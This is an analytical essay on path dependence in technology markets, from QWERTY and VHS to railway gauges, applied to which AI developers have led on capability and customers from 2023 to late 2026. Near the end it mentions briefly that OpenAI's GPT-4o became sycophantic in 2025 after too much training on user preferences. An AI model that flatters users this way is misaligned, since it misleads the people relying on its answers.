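The first adopter compares 10 with 4 and chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and so on. If the payoffs rise steadily between the columns, the first hundred adopters get 1,495 in total from A, when they could have had 1,885 from B. This market ends up with the inferior technology, but its outcome is perfectly predictable. Conversely, if R-types and S-types have equally strong preferences, neither technology is better overall, but the winner is unpredictable because each has an even chance.

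The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, the best-known critics of Arthur's conclusion, argue that the table leaves out everything people do to avoid such a result. In *Path Dependence* (1998), they point out that an owner of B could sell it below cost to the first customers and recover the money later. She could outbid A's owner because B is worth more in the end. Customers who expected a hundred others to follow them would choose B without any discount. If nobody owned B, its future users could agree among themselves to adopt it.

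In the worked example, such a rescue might be cheap, because the owner of A has to win over only the S-types who arrive before A leads by 4. At worst, the first four adopters are all S-types and need discounts of just over 6, 4, 2 and 0, about 12 in all. After that, A keeps the market permanently. The owner of B would have to pay as much as 30 to do the same with R-types. A is also worth more to the average adopter, since R-types gain 10 from it and S-types lose 6, so the better technology here is also the cheaper one to subsidise. If A's owner acts first, B loses its 40% chance of winning by luck.

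Liebowitz and Margolis divide path dependence into three degrees:

- First-degree: an early choice has lasting effects, but the outcome is no worse than the alternatives.
- Second-degree: the outcome turns out to be regrettable, but nobody could have known this at the time.
- Third-degree: the outcome is inferior, and people could have avoided it with what they knew.

They accept that the first two degrees are common. Only the third would show that a market had failed, and they say nobody has found a convincing example of it in private markets.

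This is a much weaker argument against unpredictability than against inefficiency. In second-degree path dependence, people fail to foresee which option is best. Liebowitz and Margolis also accept that an industry may settle in one of several equally good places, and that economics can't explain which. They deny only that this makes the choice inefficient. Forecasters could predict the winner if the best technology always won and everyone could recognise it at the start. But when the rivals are about equally good, or nobody yet knows how good they will become, an efficient market can be just as hard to forecast as an inefficient one.

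The economic historian Douglas Puffert, who defends the idea of path dependence, replies mainly that owners and customers lack foresight. They can't steer the market towards B if they wrongly believe that A will keep giving higher returns. He adds that which company wins matters a great deal to the companies even when either would serve the public equally well. Both points apply to AI. Developers own their models and set their own prices, so they can attract early customers by charging less, which Arthur's model rules out. But they are competing for those customers without knowing whose next model will be best.

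An accidental lead can become even more decisive when customers try to predict which technology will win. Arthur suggested that when a technology's value depends on how many people will use it later, customers choose the one they expect to win, and their choices can make it win even if they had little basis for expecting it.

### QWERTY

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, gave the idea its most famous example. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, developed the QWERTY layout around 1872 for a typewriter whose metal typebars jammed when neighbouring ones rose in quick succession. The gun maker Remington began producing the machine, but it cost $125 and sold slowly. The United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY typewriters at the start of the 1880s. Rival designs without typebars did not jam this way, and some used the Ideal layout, whose main row held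 ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words.

Then, in the late 1880s, typists learned to type by touch, and the method was adapted to Remington's keyboard from the start. David names three conditions that turned this small advantage into lock-in:

- *Technical interrelatedness.* A typewriter was useful to an office only if it could hire someone who knew the layout.
- *Economies of scale.* Employers and typists each gained more from QWERTY as the other group took it up.
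- *Investments that were hard to reverse.* A manufacturer could rearrange its keys cheaply, but a typist could not easily relearn.

Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of typewriters without typebars began offering QWERTY in place of the Ideal keyboard. David concluded that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system". As evidence that QWERTY was the wrong system, he cited wartime US Navy experiments with the Dvorak keyboard, patented in the 1930s. According to the experiments, a typist's extra speed on Dvorak repaid the cost of retraining within ten days.

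Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, discredited that evidence and found virtually no support for the view that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak. Lieutenant Commander August Dvorak, who invented the rival keyboard, supervised the Navy study, which they describe as transparently rigged. In 1956 Earl Strong tested 20 typists for the US government and advised it against switching to Dvorak, partly because the typists using it made more errors. The ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite found that Dvorak had an advantage of 2% to 6%. Donald Norman, an authority on ergonomics, told Puffert it was about 10%. Even at 10%, retraining the world's typists would probably cost more than it was worth.

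David's claim that QWERTY won by accident has held up better. Puffert notes that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's argument about typing schools. They suggested that makers of other keyboards could have trained typists themselves, but gave no evidence that any makers did so while QWERTY was becoming dominant.

Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, offer the rival explanation that QWERTY won because it was good. Some letters had to sit next to each other in the ring of typebars on Sholes's machine, and he seems to have chosen pairs that English seldom uses. Typing the 145,000 words of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi* would have made neighbouring typebars rise consecutively only 146 times with QWERTY, compared with 2,358 times with the Dvorak layout. QWERTY was therefore an excellent solution to the problem Sholes had in 1872, and the design itself was not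 an accident.

This doesn't show that QWERTY had to win in the 1890s. Its resistance to jamming can't explain why companies whose machines had no typebars gave up the Ideal layout. Galbraith and Kay also argue that QWERTY makes typists alternate hands on most of the most common letter combinations. That might explain the switch, but they tested it against Dvorak and other later layouts. A shortage of typists trained on anything else still seems the simplest explanation. To predict QWERTY's win, a forecaster in 1880 would have needed to foresee both touch typing and which machine its first teachers would use.

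### Videocassettes and operating systems

Popular accounts of the contest between VHS and Betamax usually treat it, like QWERTY, as a case of an inferior technology winning. IIASA, the Austrian institute that issued Arthur's working paper, says VHS cornered the market even though Beta was technologically better. Arthur was more careful. He suggested that the better technology had lost, but only if Beta's picture was better, as people commonly believed.

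Beta probably wasn't technically superior. Liebowitz and Margolis cite four tests by the magazine *Consumer Reports*, in which VHS had the better picture twice, Beta once, and neither once. Sony had chosen a small cassette for Beta that at first recorded for only an hour, too short for a film or an American football game. It later doubled the time by slowing the tape, and VHS makers responded with four hours of recording. When RCA began selling the four-hour VHS machine for $1,000, Zenith offered a Beta machine for $996 within the week, but buyers overwhelmingly chose VHS.

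Beta had a two-year head start, so the case also counts against the view that being first decides such contests. Liebowitz and Margolis take it as proof that markets can switch from one path to a better one. Broadcasters standardised on Beta because they cared more about editing than recording time. They rarely exchanged tapes with home users, so the two groups kept different standards for their different needs, as the cotton spinners had.

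Increasing returns did play a part, but later than Arthur had supposed. He had pointed to video rental shops, which stocked more films for the system with more users. Puffert draws on a 1992 study by Michael Cusumano and colleagues, who found that rental became important only after VHS was well ahead. In their account, VHS got its lead from longer tapes, early investment in factories, and the decision of its developer, JVC, to share the format with several large manufacturers. Other companies then backed VHS because they saw their competitors doing so and expected it to win. Quality, strategy and imitation all favoured VHS, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. RCA's judgement that customers would value recording time was less obvious then than it looks now, since Sony, which knew the market at least as well, had chosen a smaller cassette.

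Operating systems give a clearer case of a better design overcoming an established one. Microsoft's text-based DOS dominated personal computers while Apple's Macintosh already had windows and icons. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that DOS was the sensible choice while memory was expensive and processors were slow, and that the graphical design won once hardware became cheap enough. They are right about the design, but Microsoft, which had led with DOS, also supplied the graphical system that most people used. Someone who backed Apple because they expected graphical systems to win would have been right about the approach but wrong about which company would dominate.

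### Nuclear reactors and British coal wagons

Nuclear power is closer to AI in that a few governments and large companies made the important choices. Most civilian reactors use ordinary water to cool the core and slow the neutrons. In work that Puffert summarises, the economist Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that this light-water design became dominant for reasons that had little to do with its merits as a power station. Engineers had developed it for submarines, so it was ready when the US government wanted to demonstrate a peaceful use of nuclear technology quickly during the Cold War. Engineers then learned more about building light-water reactors with each one they built, so the design remained the rational choice.

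Cowan gives scientific and engineering reasons to think that other designs might have been better with the same amount of development. Nobody can check this, because the other designs never had that development. The same difficulty arises wherever experience improves a technology. The winner may be better today because it won, so its superiority doesn't show that it was the best candidate at the start. Arthur made this point about petrol cars, which gained a small lead over steam between 1896 and 1898 and then got most of the engineering effort.

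Whether a government's choice of reactor counts as a small event is also debatable. An outsider who knew about the submarine programme and the politics of the 1950s could have made a good guess at which reactor the government would choose. When a few powerful buyers decide a contest, a forecaster may predict the outcome better by studying their motives than by comparing the technologies.

The best evidence that an inferior technology can survive for decades comes from British railways, which kept using very small coal wagons until the mid-twentieth century. Va Nee Van Vleck, whom Liebowitz and Margolis cite, defended the wagons as an efficient response to local conditions because they allowed small deliveries. Peter Scott later found that few customers benefited from small deliveries. He estimated that modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56% and earned society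 a return of about 24% a year. But the collieries owned many of the wagons, the law protected their right to use them, and the railways would have saved little until most of the old stock had gone. The small wagons disappeared only after the government nationalised both industries. Better information wouldn't have solved this problem, because those who would have gained from the change could not make it on their own.

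### Railway gauges as a natural experiment

Each contest in these histories happened only once, so QWERTY's victory alone can't show whether it was bound to win or had a 30% chance. Van de Rijt's experiments did rerun contests, but the competing options did not improve with use.

Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, comes closer to a test, because builders in different regions chose separately and had a strong reason to match neighbouring lines. George Stephenson used 4 feet 8½ inches on the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, opened in 1830, because he had worked with that gauge on a coal tramway near Newcastle. His rivals for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Over half of the world's railways now use Stephenson's gauge, although engineers have mostly favoured a wider one.

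Other regions locked in to other gauges. North America had six in wide use by the 1870s, and Australia and Argentina still have three each. Unlike the Music Lab worlds, regions did not choose under identical conditions. Builders in the late 1830s wanted room for larger engines, and those in the 1860s wanted tighter curves for mountain country. Even so, Puffert finds that engineers of the same period disagreed, and that a region's gauge often depended on who happened to be in charge of its first line. Later lines nearly always copied the first line's gauge. Wherever a region eventually settled on one standard, it was one of the earliest gauges. Someone who knew all the engineering arguments could not have predicted a new region's gauge before its first line opened, but could have made a good forecast afterward from the gauge of that line.

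## Who has held the capability lead since 2023

Forecasters could predict the gauge of a region's later railway lines from the gauge of its first. The equivalent forecast for AI in March 2023 would have been that OpenAI, which had just released GPT-4, would stay in front. That forecast has held up better than talk of changing favourites suggests, since OpenAI held the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index for about 80% of the days from GPT-4's release to 5 December 2026. But OpenAI also lost the lead six times, and since June 2026 Anthropic has led on more days than OpenAI.

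### How test results become a score

For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that relates a model's capability to its expected result:

expected result = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the steepness of the curve. Epoch estimates all three jointly from all its results, so it can compare two models that were never run on the same benchmark, as long as results from other models connect their benchmarks. A model needs at least four results to get a score. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task that AI systems could complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR.

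On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.2, a model at 150 would score 50% and one at 155 would score 73%. The same five-point gap makes a much smaller difference to scores near the ceiling, where a model at 169 would score 97.8% and one at 174 would score 99.2%.

Perfect results are also a problem because the curve never reaches 100%. A perfect result would imply infinite capability, so the statistician has to replace it with a slightly lower one. On the invented benchmark, replacing it with 99% would imply a capability of 173, while 99.9% would imply about 185. A model's other results reduce the effect, but the newest models get perfect or nearly perfect results on several tests. In *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of the model that took the lead in September 2026, OpenAI lists 100% on one benchmark and 99.9% on another. Tim H (2026) raised this objection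 to the latest version of the index in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*.

### How certain the scores are

Many leads have been smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place with 162.5 (Epoch's 90% interval was 159.3 to 165.8), against 161.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro (159.0 to 164.9). If the two errors were independent and followed a bell curve, the chance that Fable 5 was the more capable model would be about 61%.

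The errors are probably not independent, so overlapping intervals can overstate the uncertainty about which model is ahead. In November Epoch began to calculate the chance that one model is more capable than another. In that month's issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported a 99% chance that GPT-6 Astra was more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, which had scored only three points lower in October. They reported a 72% chance that Astra was more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, which had tied with it in October.

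Those probabilities came with a change of method. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced a version of the ECI that gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. The switch moved scores by about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4, and four of the first nine changes of leader involved margins of 1.2 points or less. Scores from before and after the switch therefore shouldn't be combined in one ranking.

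Scores also change when Epoch adds new results. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put Astra at 166 and Fable 5.1 at 164. By late October, their scores were 169 and 166.

### Eleven changes of leader

The margin in this table is the gap between a model's score and that of the best earlier model. The first ten rows use one set of scores that Epoch AI compiled on 1 September 2026. The last two use scores Epoch gave later, so their scores aren't comparable with those above, but their margins are still meaningful.

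| Took the lead | Developer | Model | Score | Margin | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | 126.2 | – | 352 |
| 29 February 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 | 0.3 | 40 |
| 9 April 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.6 | 1.1 | 72 |
| 20 June 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 1.2 | 84 |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI | o1-mini | 136.6 | 6.6 | 200 |
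| 31 March 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | 2.0 | 16 |
| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI | o3 | 147.1 | 2.4 | 216 |
| 18 November 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 2.8 | 23 |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 2.0 | 180 |
| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0.8 | About 86 |
| Early September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 2 | About 67 |
| 9 November 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 5 | 26 by 5 December |

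Anthropic may already have lost its latest lead. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) lists the two models as the top two on the index, and Parekh's newsletter put both at about 174. If GPT-6.2 Astra is slightly ahead, the lead will have changed for the twelfth time.

Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, already counts twelve but doesn't list them. It starts GPT-4 at 122 instead of 126, so it seems to use a different set of scores. The count depends on which set is used. In a table that Epoch AI compiled around May 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's best model by 0.7 points in February and held first place for two weeks. In the September scores, the same model was 1.6 points behind. Counting that lead would bring the total to thirteen.

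The lead changed eleven times in just under 45 months, or once every 4.1 months (2.95 times a year). If changes came at a constant rate, the chance of a year without one would be e^(−2.95), or about 5%. With thirteen changes, it would be about 3%. GPT-4 had the longest unbroken lead, at two weeks short of a year.

OpenAI's leads lasted much longer than its rivals', so a constant rate of losing the lead describes this record poorly. OpenAI lost first place about once for every six months it spent there, while Anthropic and Google together lost it about once for every eight weeks. At OpenAI's rate, the chance of keeping the lead for a year would be 13%.

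OpenAI also repeatedly regained the lead, which matters to anyone who needs to predict the leader on a particular date and doesn't mind if the lead changes hands before then. For every day up to 5 December 2025, the table shows who led a year later. The leader on a given day also led a year later 61% of the time, while predicting OpenAI every day would have been right 74% of the time. These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because the starting dates cover less than three years and the choice of OpenAI benefits from hindsight. From 9 June to 5 December 2026, OpenAI led on only about 37% of days.

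### Are leads getting longer?

Leads have not lengthened, as they should have if being ahead in capability made it easier to stay ahead. The lead changed hands four times in the first half of the period, up to late January 2025, and seven times in the second half. This is only weak evidence that leads are getting shorter, because a split at least this uneven would happen about 27% of the time if changes were equally likely at any point.

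Developers have also been releasing models faster, which gives rivals more chances to overtake. Counting record-breaking models instead of months gives a slightly different picture. In the first half, four of the six new records after GPT-4 came from a company that wasn't already leading. From then until June 2026, five of eleven did. OpenAI, for instance, broke its own record three times between December 2025 and April 2026. Leaders may have become a little better at extending a lead, but the numbers are too small to be sure.

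OpenAI's repeated returns to the lead could reflect cumulative advantage, with each lead bringing in money and researchers for the next. They could equally come from strengths that OpenAI had from the start and that didn't depend on being first. Anthropic's record is hard to reconcile with a strong version of cumulative advantage, because it lost the lead in September 2024 and regained it 21 months later.

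### A steadier pace and a partly stable group

The pace of progress has been much easier to describe than the order of the companies. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. From then until June 2026, the top score rose in an almost straight line, by 14 points a year according to Epoch AI's estimate. All thirteen record-breaking models were within about two points of that line, even though the leading company changed five times.

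Epoch drew the line through those same models, so the close fit isn't a successful forecast. Extended to mid-November, the line gives a score of 168, with a 90% prediction interval of 164.5 to 174. Fable 5.2, scored with the new method, came in at the top edge of that range, so even the pace of progress can differ from what the trend predicts.

Membership of the leading group has been less stable than the pace. The following table shows how many points each developer's best model was behind the top score at three dates, using the September 2026 data throughout:

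| Developer | End of July 2024 | End of July 2025 | End of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | First | 4.5 | First |
| OpenAI | 1.2 | First | 0.8 |
| Google | 2.8 | 1.7 | 5.4 |
| xAI | No score yet | 0.6 | 6.3 |
| Meta | 1.0 | 14.5 | 7.3 |
| Mistral (France) | 2.5 | 12.2 | 20.0 |
| Best Chinese developer | 4.7 (Alibaba) | 2.7 (Alibaba) | 5.2 (Moonshot) |

In mid-2024, the top score was rising by about six points a year, so one point represented about two months of progress. In 2026, one point represented less than four weeks. Google's gap was therefore no larger in time in August 2026 than in July 2024, although it was nearly twice as large in points.

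Of the five developers within three points of the top in July 2024, only OpenAI and Google were still that close a year later. Anthropic had slipped to 4.5 points behind but regained first place in June 2026. Mistral also fell back and never recovered. Meta fell about a year behind with its Llama 4 models, but Muse later closed roughly half the gap in points. xAI came within 0.6 points of first place in July 2025, so a small revision of the scores could have added it to the list of leaders, but it has since slipped back.

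Google has twice caught up after trailing. In December 2023 its Gemini 1.0 Pro was more than nine points behind GPT-4, or about a year and a half of progress at the pace of the time, yet Google took the lead 15 months later. By August 2026 its best model scored slightly below Moonshot's Kimi K3. Google rejoined the leaders on 13 October when it publicly released Gemini 4 Argon, which Mantell and Stewart put at 166, three points behind Astra and Opus 5.5.

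Only OpenAI and Anthropic were within five points of the top at all three dates, and every leader since March 2023 has been one of them or Google. Predicting that the next leader would be one of these three companies has been much safer than predicting which one. But Google's recovery shows that a company with enough money and computing power can close a large gap.

### How far behind are Chinese and open-weight models?

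The lag of the best Chinese models has no steady trend. The September scores show how long before each Chinese release a leading American model had already passed the same score:

| Chinese model | Released | First leading model to pass its score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | OpenAI's o1 | 1 month |
| Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking | July 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | 3 months |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | 7 months |
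| Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5 | 6 months |
| Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro | 5 months |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | July 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro | 4 months |

These lags are measured on the day of release, when they are shortest. The best Chinese developer has also changed, from DeepSeek to Alibaba to Moonshot, and the position has moved back and forth since. DeepSeek was only a month behind when it released R1, but more than eight months behind when it released V4 Pro in April 2026.

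Epoch AI found that open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, lagged by an average of four months and eight points in early 2026. These figures are hard to reconcile, since eight points is almost seven months of progress at 14 points a year. Epoch AI also sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to the benchmarks, which is another reason the four-month figure may be low.

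The lag in cybersecurity was six to seven months in October. Mantell and Stewart gave the best open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, a score of 160 on a separate cybersecurity index. That is between the scores of OpenAI's March (157) and April (162) models, while Astra and Opus 5.5 had reached 171.

A developer half a year behind the leader can still affect what happens. Bogaart and colleagues reported that, in tests on isolated computers, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Anyone can download the model, so a safety plan that covers only the leading company would miss it.

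### Other rankings and hidden models

A single index hides differences between fields. Epoch also publishes separate scores for mathematics and software engineering, on the same scale as the general index. Lee found that Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. OpenAI had described Astra as state of the art in software engineering. Kan and colleagues ranked Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, first overall on another test, GDPx, but also called it bad at software engineering.

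Rankings of general ability also differ. In November, Artificial Analysis placed Opus 5.5 about two points above the original Astra, but Epoch thought Astra was probably more capable. In a test of business workflows by Artificial Analysis (2026), xAI's Grok 4.6 scored 67%, just behind Astra at 69% and well ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 60%, but on Epoch's index Grok 4.6 was about five points below GPT-5.6 Sol. A company outside the leading group on a broad index can therefore be near the top in a particular field.

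Unreleased models are a more serious problem, because including them can change who counts as the leader. Google led for 16 days in spring 2025, but Epoch AI dates the publication of OpenAI's o3 to 20 December 2024, nearly four months before its release. If o3 was already as good in December as the version OpenAI released in April, Google was never ahead that spring. There would have been nine changes of leader instead of eleven, and OpenAI would have led without a break for 14 months. The estimated chance of an unbroken year in the lead would rise to about 9%.

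Between August and October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. According to Globaia's summary, Anthropic's models improved by about 15 points a year on the company's own version of the index before October 2025, and about 29 points a year after that. METR's rough guess was that AI help with research accounted for 80% of the speed-up.

If Anthropic alone is speeding up this much, its leads could start to lengthen in a way the public record can't yet show. If OpenAI and Google are speeding up just as much, the lead could keep changing hands. METR studied only Anthropic, which redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't tell which is the case.

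## Customers and revenue: does a lead in AI feed itself?

Leads in capability have not grown longer since 2023, but leads in customers might. Developers can spend revenue from customers on computing power, which should make their next model better and attract more customers. If that loop were strong, OpenAI, which had the most customers in 2023, should have pulled further ahead. But by late 2026 it trailed Anthropic among American businesses, although Anthropic had less than half of OpenAI's revenue at the end of 2025.

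### How customers moved

GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that went on general sale in June 2022, was the first AI product to succeed in offices. Okta, which manages logins for companies, has tracked business accounts since then and found that ChatGPT, launched that November, overtook Copilot. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had over 900 million users by early 2026. But its market share fell as Google's Gemini grew, and in June 2026 the analytics company Sensor Tower found that ChatGPT no longer had a majority of assistant use.

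The best monthly record of business customers comes from Ramp, which handles expenses and corporate cards for American firms. In October 2025, Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (2025) still showed OpenAI more than 20 points ahead of Anthropic. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026) showed that Anthropic made one of its largest monthly gains in January, and Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reported that it passed OpenAI in April. Anthropic has led every month since.

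| Share of firms on Ramp paying each developer | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 14.3% | 35.8% | −21.5 |
| January 2026 | 19.5% | 35.9% | −16.4 |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% | 2.1 |
| June 2026 | 42.4% | 39.5% | 2.9 |
| August 2026 | 43.8% | 39.8% | 4.0 |
| October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% | 4.2 |

Part of the jump between April and June probably reflects a change in Ramp's sample, because OpenAI also gained seven points in those two months. The sample grew from more than 50,000 firms in the spring to more than 85,000 by the autumn (VentureBeat, 2026; Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). It over-represents technology firms and omits large corporations that use other expense systems.

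*OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) reported in late August that OpenAI was growing faster than Anthropic. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, suggested that developers liked OpenAI's latest products, while the cost of Anthropic's Fable model and the company's data storage rules put customers off. But the recovery was slight, and Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) showed Anthropic's lead widening in August. The monthly changes in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) imply that OpenAI narrowed the gap to about three points in September, when it released GPT-6 Astra, but lost that gain in October.

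These figures count a firm that pays $20 a month the same as one that pays millions. But Kharazian found that 1% of businesses, or about 850 firms in a sample of 85,000, account for 80% of the revenue that goes to OpenAI and Anthropic.

Revenue changed even faster than customer numbers. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) compared the companies' run rates, meaning recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. Anthropic's grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026. OpenAI's grew from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reported that OpenAI ended November at $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and 20% below its goal.

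Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in reported revenue ($17 billion against $10 billion in the third quarter) somewhat overstates the difference in sales. 中财网's *OpenAI收入增长停滞 Anthropic展现盈利潜力* (2026) notes that part of the lead comes from how the two companies record sales made through cloud providers.

The customer lead and the capability lead have moved in opposite directions for much of this period. OpenAI ranked first on Epoch's index from December 2025 to June 2026, but Anthropic overtook it among businesses during those months. OpenAI regained the capability lead in September, but its revenue barely grew in October and November. This is partly because engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Kharazian could assign to a department, so a popular coding tool could matter more than a few points on a general index.

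### From revenue to computing power

A feedback loop widens a lead only if the combined effect of its steps is strong enough. Suppose the leader has R times its rival's revenue, and one round of investment and new models turns this ratio into R^g. The lead grows only if g is greater than 1. If g is 0.5, a company with twice its rival's revenue has 1.41 times as much after one round and 1.19 times after two. If g is 1.5, the ratio grows to 2.83 and then to 4.76.

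The weak step is probably the one from computing power to capability. Goldstein and Salib point out that doubling a model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more computing power. If it takes a thousand times more, performance rises roughly as computing power raised to the exponent 0.1, so a company with twice its rival's computing power gets a model about 7% better. For the company's lead to grow, that model would have to bring in more than twice the rival's revenue.

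That sounds implausible, but it can't be ruled out. A slightly better model may finish a job that its rival leaves half done, and businesses do pay for the best models. In October the most advanced models of Anthropic and OpenAI accounted for 69.5% of the spending that Kharazian tracked. But GPT-6.2 Astra did little for OpenAI's sales, even though it is about level with Anthropic's best model on Epoch's index. Insiders blamed the stall in revenue growth on the model's disappointing debut, a judgement repeated in the headline *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026).

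Revenue also pays for only part of AI developers' computing power. OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion last quarter, more than its revenue. Investors covered the loss, so the loop depends on what they expect. When OpenAI's growth stalled, it struggled to complete a $20 billion funding round even after lowering its target, while Anthropic raised $81 billion by going public. A faster-growing company can therefore gain a much larger advantage in funding than in sales. This funding advantage is the best evidence that a lead in customers reinforces itself, though the evidence covers only a few months.

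Companies with other sources of money can get computing power before they have customers. *AI to ROI News & Analysis* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reported in October that SpaceX had raised $40 billion from the investment firm Apollo to buy AI chips. SpaceX's AI division still has a small share of the firms on Ramp, at 6.3%, but that share rose 2.2 points in October alone, twice Anthropic's gain. Kharazian attributes the growth to a strong coding product and "an immense compute advantage", and expects a three-way race.

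### Is AI a natural monopoly?

Some economists and legal scholars expect the AI industry to end up with one or a few suppliers whatever happens in the current contest. An industry is a *natural monopoly* if one firm can serve the whole market more cheaply than two could. Writing C for the cost of production and splitting the total quantity Q into Q₁ and Q₂, the condition is

C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

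High fixed costs can help a leading developer extend its lead. The legal scholar Tejas Narechania argued in 2022 that this applies to machine learning, because training a model is expensive and answering one more question is cheap, so the average cost falls as use grows. He also argued that the first product on the market collects data from its users, improves, and attracts more users. In 2024 he and Ganesh Sitaraman called for early intervention, because a monopolist would be better able to resist regulation later. Their options include regulating prices, as governments do for utilities, and building a public alternative. The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra say competition among developers is fierce today but economies of scale may concentrate the market in future.

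Goldstein, a philosopher, and Salib, a law professor, reply that training costs are small compared with the size of the market. They suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and $5 billion to run, and brings in over $10 billion. One company could serve those customers for $6 billion. Two companies that each trained a model and split the same customers would spend $7 billion together, a sixth more. The industry would still meet the definition of a natural monopoly, but the market would easily support both companies.

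This calculation understates the cost of competing because it counts only a single training run. A developer that trains one model and stops will have nothing competitive to sell a year later, so the estimate should include the cost of developing new models. OpenAI spent more than $23 billion last quarter to earn $10 billion. Some of that went on serving customers, but a newcomer hoping to match OpenAI would still need far more than $1 billion. Goldstein and Salib attribute such losses to investment in research and growth, which is probably right, but developers need that investment to remain competitive.

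Second, Goldstein and Salib argue that followers can catch up cheaply. GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a much better model, and reported a training cost of just over $5 million. Critics objected that this figure left out the cost of the research behind the model. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure for GPT-4 leaves out research too, and that others can now build on DeepSeek's published work for about the same $5 million.

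They cite an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, matching a model costs about 40% less after six months and 88% less after two years. Contrary to what they suggest, six months of progress is therefore not enough to make a frontier model cheap unless the follower can also copy some of the leader's methods.

Followers have also taken few paying customers so far. Only 3.6% of the firms on Ramp used open-weight models in August. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found in June that cheaper Chinese and open models had not visibly reduced either leader's business. These models may still hold prices down. The average price of a million tokens (the word fragments developers charge for) was 41% lower in September than at its peak in March. But OpenAI and Anthropic were also competing with each other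 on price. Anthropic cut the price of its small Haiku model by 90% to match OpenAI's Luna, according to Rike and Buchanan.

The reply is more convincing on user data. A developer learns less from each additional user, and too much training on what users like can make a model worse, as when OpenAI's GPT-4o became sycophantic in 2025. Since late 2024, most progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. That method needs well-designed problems more than conversations with customers. The record since 2023 supports the reply, because Anthropic matched OpenAI's models despite ChatGPT's enormous audience. Goldstein and Salib allow that user data could become important again for practical work such as an electrician's, where a model might have to learn by directing people on the job.

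Their last argument is that AI products differ. If one model is better at mathematics and another at writing code, a customer may pay for both even when one is better on average.

Goldstein and Salib conclude that governments should leave the market alone for now. They draw on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who showed that companies innovate most when they face enough competition to need new products but not so much that they can't profit from them. They also think a regulator would have to guess which research will succeed, when "everyone is bad at forecasting the trajectory of AI". Even if they are right, they have shown only that a leader would find it hard to charge monopoly prices for long. Their argument is less reassuring if the worry is which developer first reaches a decisive capability, since a follower six months behind might arrive too late.

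### Do customers stay, and do they copy one another?

A company that builds its software around one developer's model may find it expensive to switch. An article from 中财网 makes this argument about Anthropic, whose customers often embed Claude deeply in their daily work. Yet many businesses avoid depending on a single supplier. In January 2026, 16% of the firms on Ramp paid both OpenAI and Anthropic, up from 8% a year earlier.

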